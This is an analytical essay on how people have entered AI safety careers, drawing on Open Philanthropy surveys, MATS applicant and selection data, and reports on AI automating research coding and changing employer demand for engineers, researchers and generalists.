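Survey respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 answers, which included both books about AI and more general influences like a supportive family. Respondents then rated 34 named organisations, works and discussion sites. Open Philanthropy gave an item 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and subtracted points on the same scale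 if it had hindered. Finally, respondents chose the three of these 34 that had helped them most.

The top group included the works of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as well as 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, local and university effective altruism groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI were in a second tier because they matched the top group on some measures and did worse on others. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to rate LessWrong separately from Yudkowsky's writing, much of which appeared there, so the forum's position understates its importance.

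Even so, organisations influenced these people more than reading did. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites the rest. On one measure that also included conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30% and written works about 15%. The idea that the field used to consist of people who had entered it through reading is therefore exaggerated, at least for the late 2010s.

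Respondents had typically first encountered effective altruist, rationalist or similar ideas in 2015, at about age 20. Open Philanthropy found that someone the respondent knew played a part in 36% of these first encounters. Often that person was the main influence, but sometimes a friend had just recommended a book or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, so it is hard to say whether the friend or the text mattered more. LessWrong and the fan fiction were somewhat more common starting points in this group than in a much larger survey of effective altruists from the same year.

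Respondents also reported negative feelings about rationalist organisations and writing more often than about other items, even where the overall influence was strongly positive. The survey reached few people whom the writing had put off completely, since most of them would not have been working in these areas. If there were many such people, new routes into the field could have brought them in.

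### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, and most of the influences they described dated from 2020 to 2022, after GPT-3 but almost entirely before ChatGPT. When respondents named their four main influences without a list to choose from, 25% mentioned a university group and 20% mentioned 80,000 Hours. Yudkowsky's writing came up in 11% of responses, Bostrom's in 4%, LessWrong in 4% and MATS in 2%.

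Between 37 and 61 respondents (11% to 19%) named at least one of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong, depending on how many people named more than one. At most 13 named MATS or Redwood's bootcamps. More than two years after GPT-3, conceptual writing was still a much more common influence among these respondents than the new machine-learning programmes.

Bergal's essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. The way the funder found its respondents was biased, and respondents who knew who was asking may also have thought first of projects the funder had paid for.

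Respondents also answered questions about many named influences, then chose their top four. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, published some of the results, rounded to the nearest five, in an appeal for donations.

| Influence | Mentions without a list | Mentions after seeing a list |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
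| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong | 12 | 40 |

LessWrong received more than three times as many mentions when people saw its name than when they answered from memory, while Yudkowsky's writing received only slightly more. People may remember a striking author without help but forget a website they visited every week for years. They may also have been polite to familiar names. Open Philanthropy's mentions rose from 14 to 60, which suggests that politeness to the funder played some part. After the 2020 survey, it had warned that readers should perhaps mostly ignore its high ranking, partly because it could see who gave which answer.

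### Comparing the two surveys

The 2020 and 2023 figures for Yudkowsky's writing can't be compared directly. In 2020 it was in the top group of a ranking that combined four measures, and Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought would do more good. The 2023 figure, 11%, is a percentage that counts each person equally.

The difference matters because few respondents give even the popular answers to an open question. In 2020 CFAR came fourth among the named people, organisations, works and sites in the unweighted count, although fewer than 8% of respondents had listed it. By that standard, Yudkowsky's 11% in 2023 is high. Open Philanthropy also published the 2020 results as shares of all answers. On that measure, Yudkowsky's 37 mentions in 2023 would be only 2.8% if every respondent gave four answers.

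The two groups of respondents also differed in ways that nobody can now correct for. Both surveys were by invitation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy mainly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do especially valuable work, and it favoured those who had come to its attention since 2017. In 2023 it found respondents less systematically and included promising people early in their careers. If more of the 2023 respondents were recent students, university groups would score higher even if people entered the field in the same ways as before.

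CFAR no longer appears in the published 2023 list, which includes influences with as few as five mentions. Its workshops with MIRI had stopped in early 2020, so few people could have attended one in the period the survey mainly covered. Yet one respondent in nine named Yudkowsky's writing. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that his writing still had readers after the workshops that had turned such readers into recruits ended.

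### Reading as an early stage

The career stories in Bergal's essay show another problem with counting readers and engineers as separate groups. Neel Nanda read Yudkowsky's fan fiction at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At 17 or 18 Nanda went to ESPR, a summer programme, and later spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge. After a call, 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to people doing experimental work at AI companies. Until then, AI safety had seemed vague and rather weird to Nanda, and a career in finance had seemed more likely.

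After graduating in 2020, Nanda nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street but spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. The first, at the Future of Humanity Institute, was theoretical, and Nanda calls it "kind of useless impact wise". In the second, at DeepMind, Nanda did experimental work, learned real skills and began to see the field as a possible career. Nanda then took a job at Anthropic under Chris Olah and discovered a talent for studying the insides of neural networks.

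Nanda would count as a reader of rationalist fiction in a survey about how people first heard of AI safety, but probably as an intern with experimental experience in a survey about what led to their jobs.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, also read the fan fiction and LessWrong at school, but did not expect very capable AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He ranks his university's effective altruism group as his most important influence. *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, comes second, and the fan fiction fourth. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about such risks, before he attended the machine-learning bootcamp.

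Six of the stories are about people in technical AI safety or the organisations that fund and train them. Books or fan fiction appear early in four of the six, and all six people credit personal contacts or programmes with moving them towards a job. Marius Hobbhahn does not count his copy of *Superintelligence* among his most important influences. Bergal chose the stories, and an AI model summarised most of them, so they cannot show how common any route is.

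Bergal suspects that programmes and events often prompt people to seriously consider a career change after they have followed the subject online for a while in a more detached way. If that is common, reading interests people in the field and meeting others leads them to act on that interest. Experimental training then gets them hired. If the field adds more of this training, it will seem to have replaced its readers with engineers, even where the engineers are the same people a few years later.

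### People who arrived after 2023

Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people who do valuable AI safety work entered through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is an impression, but Bergal has funded this kind of recruitment since 2021 and has talked to many of the people involved. The timing also fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Newcomers may still read as much, since someone can find an essay about AI risk without first joining effective altruism.

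Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have published a third survey, so there is little data on recent entrants. LessWrong was still the fourth most common source of applicants in one recent MATS round, just ahead of 80,000 Hours. But an applicant can hear about MATS on LessWrong after years of machine-learning work, so this ranking does not show that the site brought applicants into the field.

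Completed applications also rose, from 1,184 for MATS's sixth cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, in the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* If the same number of applicants had come from LessWrong in both cohorts, the site's share would still have fallen by 46%. The growth was not steady, as two of the three cohorts in between had fewer than 1,300 applications.

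The audience for conceptual writing has become much larger. Lightcone reports that LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years. The website it built for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might soon overtake people, reportedly had more than 9 million views within its first year. Lightcone was asking for money when it gave these figures, and most visitors to either site will never apply for a safety job. Still, the larger audience has probably produced at least as many recruits as the small one of 2015.

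One Lightcone donor, who first learned about AI risk on LessWrong, expected the site to matter less in future because the subject is now popular and people have many other places to discuss it. The donor wrote that LessWrong's effects used to be large drops in an eye-dropper and are now "(large) drops in a bucket", which is another example of the composition effect. The donor still thought the site was worth $10,000.

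### Whether reading still helps applicants

The best evidence on what selectors value comes from MATS's summer 2026 round, which had about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched its own. It also asked which AI safety courses, programmes and other activities they had taken part in. Research mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted.

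MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares applicants ranked by at least one group of mentors with applicants ranked by none. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the fifth that agreed least with MATS's order of risks and 15.1% in the fifth that agreed most. The number of past AI safety activities made almost no difference to whether an applicant was ranked.

MATS measures the strength of such a relationship with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one they did not rank, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.646 for agreement about risks, 0.597 for years of involvement with AI safety, and 0.525 for number of activities. Only 1,235 applicants gave a usable answer about their years of involvement.

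Among the 791 applicants for experimental projects who reached the last stage, how they thought about AI risk predicted mentors' choices about as well as how they did on a standard coding test. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports an AUC of 0.612 for agreement about risks and 0.606 for the coding test, which 676 of them had taken.

This does not mean that MATS tested them on conceptual writing. Its formula for choosing which experimental applicants went through to the last stage was:

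```
score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics
```

The formula has no term for knowledge of AI safety. ML engineering makes up 17.5% of the score, and research skills count for almost three times as much. When MATS added the number of past activities to this score, its predictions of mentors' choices did not improve. Adding agreement about risks may have helped slightly, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

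Agreement about risks is also a poor measure of how much an applicant has read. An applicant could learn the field's usual view from Bostrom, an introductory course or a colleague, and a well-read applicant who disagreed with MATS would score low. Stronger applicants may simply be better informed. But the results suggest that selectors still prefer people who share the field's view of the problem, wherever they learned it.

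After fellows are admitted, mentors still judge them on their knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, as well as on technical skill and how well they carry out research, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Knowing people in the field helps too. MATS (2026) found that the type of reference that best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant was one from someone at an AI safety organisation.

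The amount of reading a newcomer needs has probably also fallen. Lightcone says that in 2017 it took more than 200 hours to learn enough from public material to contribute to alignment, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 many people could do so after spending 20 to 30 hours on the best LessWrong posts. Lightcone is praising its own work, but MIRI's old reading list makes the first figure believable. An employer can reasonably leave 30 hours of reading until after hiring someone, but not years of reading. People who expect to choose research questions for others will need to read much more, but employers have few such jobs for beginners.

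LessWrong is also useful to people who came to AI safety through machine learning. MATS recommends that applicants use it and the AI Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site, to share ideas and get feedback. An engineer with no contacts in the field can post an experiment there, where people who might later hire them can read it.

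## What happens to the demand for engineers when AI writes the code

If employers hired engineers because experiments needed a lot of code, they should look for other qualities once AI writes most of it. More money and wider concern about AI would not cause this shift, since neither gives an employer a reason to care less about programming. The test is imperfect because money and concern both kept growing in 2026, but AI has changed the daily work so much that an effect on hiring should be fairly easy to see.

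### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to publish impressive ones because it sells Claude, the language model that writes the code. Anthropic filed papers for its stock-market listing in October 2026 and later amended them. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, put Claude's share at over 80% for May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code.

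The increase in code volume exaggerates the productivity gain. In the second quarter of 2026, when the increase was only eightfold, Anthropic already thought it almost certainly overstated its engineers' gain. In March it had asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic suspected was also somewhat high.

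Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Reuters reports 1% in March). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure to inform the public. The company's own models rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Claude could lead a piece of work without doing it alone, and none of the work was fully autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The 26% figure depends on what the models count as leading, so the increase is better evidence than the figure itself, provided the models applied the same standard in both months.

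These figures cover the whole company, and most of its research is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out. Safety researchers therefore don't seem to hand less of their work to AI than their colleagues do.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence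 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

### An experiment with few people in it

Coding is only part of an experimenter's job, but AI has begun to take over the rest as well. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents based on Claude studied a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic scored the result like this:

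```
share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, which is slightly more than Anthropic gives one of its fellows for a month.

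The method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring guide. In the research on emergent misalignment, a reader of conceptual writing could have added most at steps like these. The agents did the parts that employers had been hiring engineers to do.

### What employers expected in late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, a year and a half after MATS's first round of interviews with employers, John Teichman held 23 interviews for MATS Research. He spoke with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and businesses that work on safety. Most of the discussion was about technical work, and a smaller number of interviews were about policy.

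Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, who run experiments quickly. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who start new research directions, to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the day-to-day experimental work. Over the next two to five years, employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, interpersonal skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

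When a reader asked whether the findings from 2024 had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. They were now looking for people who were part Connector and part Iterator, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste".

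This is the best evidence so far that demand follows the work, because employers gave automation as the reason for the change they expected. It is still a forecast, and MATS describes its results as a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many organisations made up the majority. The continuing preference for Iterators is weak evidence against this explanation, because employers had seen AI take over a good deal of the coding but very little of the research. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, but Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development even in February 2026, after the interviews had ended.

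According to the interviews, the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations with money to spend still turned away promising candidates and hired people who needed little supervision. MATS called research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive" skill. Employers took it to include planning a project of the right size and setting priorities.

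Taste is hard to see in an application. The strongest signals for employers were their own experience of working with a candidate and recommendations from colleagues they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Even the usual three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision, though some employers wanted four-week trials so that they could see four or five times as many candidates. MATS has an interest in finding that working together is a strong signal, since it runs fellowships in which mentors get to know future applicants. But employers that hire MATS graduates have had their own staff spend time as mentors, which suggests that they value what they learn about candidates this way.

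### Better judgement or better engineering

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten days: two to choose it and interpret the results, and eight to build and run it. An Anthropic employee estimated that models implement and test people's ideas about ten times as fast as before. If building and running the experiment took 0.8 days instead of eight, the whole experiment would take 2.8 days, and choosing and interpreting would go from 20% of the work to 71%. A researcher who used to finish two experiments in 20 working days could finish seven, and would therefore need to find more experiments worth doing.

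In 2024, employers told MATS they wanted about 50 Iterators for every one or two Connectors. If each Iterator gets through 3.6 times as many experiments, 50 of them need ideas from four to seven Connectors. Alternatively, an employer can keep one or two Connectors and manage with 14 Iterators. The outcome depends on how many useful experiments there are. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks a lot of fairly obvious safety work remains, and an employer who agrees could keep hiring many experimenters because each now achieves more.

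Automation may also raise the standard for engineers. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when the AI has designed something badly and tells it what to fix, while a junior often accepts the code and builds on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. On this view, employers still want engineers for their judgement about code, but have less use for someone who has just learned to write it.

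This is most likely at the AI companies, where some safety staff turn research into working products. A change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests must not make it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders cannot practise this work, and the companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Applicants from fellowships have a better chance of getting a research job.

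The advantage of seniority may be smaller than the interviewees thought. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and found that expertise helped, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. By June, many of its staff also believed that Claude's code was about as good as their own. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the same check on old changes, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site and missed the rest, so good reviewers still have work to do.

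Research taste may not stay a human speciality either. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it to choose instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose choice was better. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time (plus or minus about eight percentage points) for its best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human choice was poor, the result does not mean that Claude has better taste than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more interesting, and Anthropic thinks taste could be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

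An employer who believed that would hesitate to pay a new recruit much more for having taste, because the premium might disappear before the recruit finished training. The employer might sensibly hire people who already have taste and train fewer beginners.

### Where beginners would learn

New employees at Anthropic traditionally start with small tasks that someone else specifies, such as fixing a button. They then get goals and work out their own methods, and the most senior people decide which problems the team works on. Claude can now do much of the early work. If people develop research taste by running experiments, as MATS believes many Iterators do, employers that leave the experiments to AI will eventually have fewer people with taste to hire.

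Beginners may also lose chances to get to know colleagues. One Anthropic employee said people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, and now ask Claude, which is faster but leaves nobody owing a colleague a favour. This is one person's experience, but losing these chances matters more in a field where the best way to get a job is to have worked with someone.

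So far, though, the most promising beginners seem to be doing well. Kairos, which runs the training programme SPAR, used to think its best participants would take one to three years to start making a difference. By mid-2026 it had cut the estimate to five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, since more people were leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The estimate covers roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants, chosen by Kairos itself, so we can't infer much from it about everyone else. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

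Selection criteria from 2026 fit the forecasts reasonably well. MATS's formula for experimental applicants that summer gave much more weight to research skills than to ML engineering. Google DeepMind lets candidates use AI coding tools in its engineering interviews, which fits a test meant to resemble the job better than one meant only to thin out applications. But according to its advert for alignment researchers, Anthropic conducts all interviews for the role in Python, even though Claude writes nearly all the company's code. Criteria from a single year cannot show a trend, and the two-year period in which employers expected Connectors to gain value doesn't end until late 2027.

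### Whether reading becomes useful again

Greater demand for ideas might favour people who know the conceptual literature. AI makes the fastest progress on work with a clear measure of success, such as the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model. Conceptual work rarely has such a measure, because hard thought may be the only way to check an argument about future AI. People could therefore keep their advantage over AI there for longer.

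AI also makes it easier for someone with an idea to test it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that they were becoming more "full-stack", or able to succeed at tasks outside their usual expertise. A philosopher with a good question about language models' preferences can now ask a coding agent to build the dataset and run the first comparison, without the 200 hours of practice that Catherine Olsson in 2018 told beginners to expect. The philosopher would still need to know enough to notice the agent's mistakes.

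Even so, employers may not go back to recruiting people for what they have read. They judge a candidate's taste by work they have seen the candidate do, and reading produces no work to judge. Conceptual work is hard to automate because there is no clear measure of its quality, but this also makes it hard for employers to tell whether an applicant is good at it, as MIRI found in the 2010s.

MATS's interviewees wanted researchers to have a broader view of the field. They recommended that fellows learn about forecasting and the economics of computing, consider which dangers are plausible, and examine what each research programme assumes. Conceptual writing covers much of this. But employers wanted it added to the training of people who can already do research, and a fellow could learn most of it from mentors and seminars.

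### The claim that generalists are now scarcer

Some field-builders think AI safety now needs other staff more than it needs researchers. In April 2026 Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the hardest jobs to fill were for programme managers, recruiters, grant-makers, chiefs of staff and founders. They said a research vacancy would attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who met the basic requirements. They also thought AI might take over safety research sooner than most other work, and saw less benefit in adding researchers, especially below the top 10%.

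Their evidence was two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people. They were also announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme from Kairos and Constellation that would train 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Others heard from at most seven people at AI safety organisations, who gave more mixed answers. Several had trouble finding generalists, but the leader of a small research organisation said this was not among their main problems and that a personal referral had solved it the last time.

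Training programmes responded quickly. According to Kairos, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders, the Gen Stream programme ran a pilot, and many people began moving from research into generalist work. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos grew from three people in January to 12, and advertised ten more jobs in areas such as running events, supporting student groups and incubating new organisations. BlueDot Impact held an online event called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a title similar to that of Andy Jones's appeal for engineers five years earlier.

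Growth in funding explains this shortage at least as well as automation does. Topaz and colleagues expected funding to grow substantially over the next two or three years and warned that it would go unused without people to spend it well. Kairos also cited available funding as one of its reasons for expanding. A field that makes many more grants needs more managers and grant-makers, even if its researchers still write all their own code.

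These generalist jobs also require more knowledge of AI safety than many engineering jobs do. The basic requirements that so few applicants met included "meaningful AI safety context", which for some jobs meant more than an introductory course. A reader who did similar work at a think tank objected that a really good manager could learn a new field well enough in two or three weeks. One author replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers often take months to understand the field's priorities well enough to make good ones. If the author is right, knowing the arguments about AI risk may now help an applicant more in management than in research.

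Kairos has also taken up a recruitment method that MIRI and CFAR used in the 2010s, the short residential workshop. It found that these workshops were the best way it knew to get people who had already heard about AI safety into full-time jobs in the field, and it expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. It is also building Talent Commons, a database where training programmes can share what they know about their participants with employers. Participants have to consent, and can see and add to their own records. If employers use it, a candidate could benefit from a mentor's good opinion even if the employer doesn't know the mentor.
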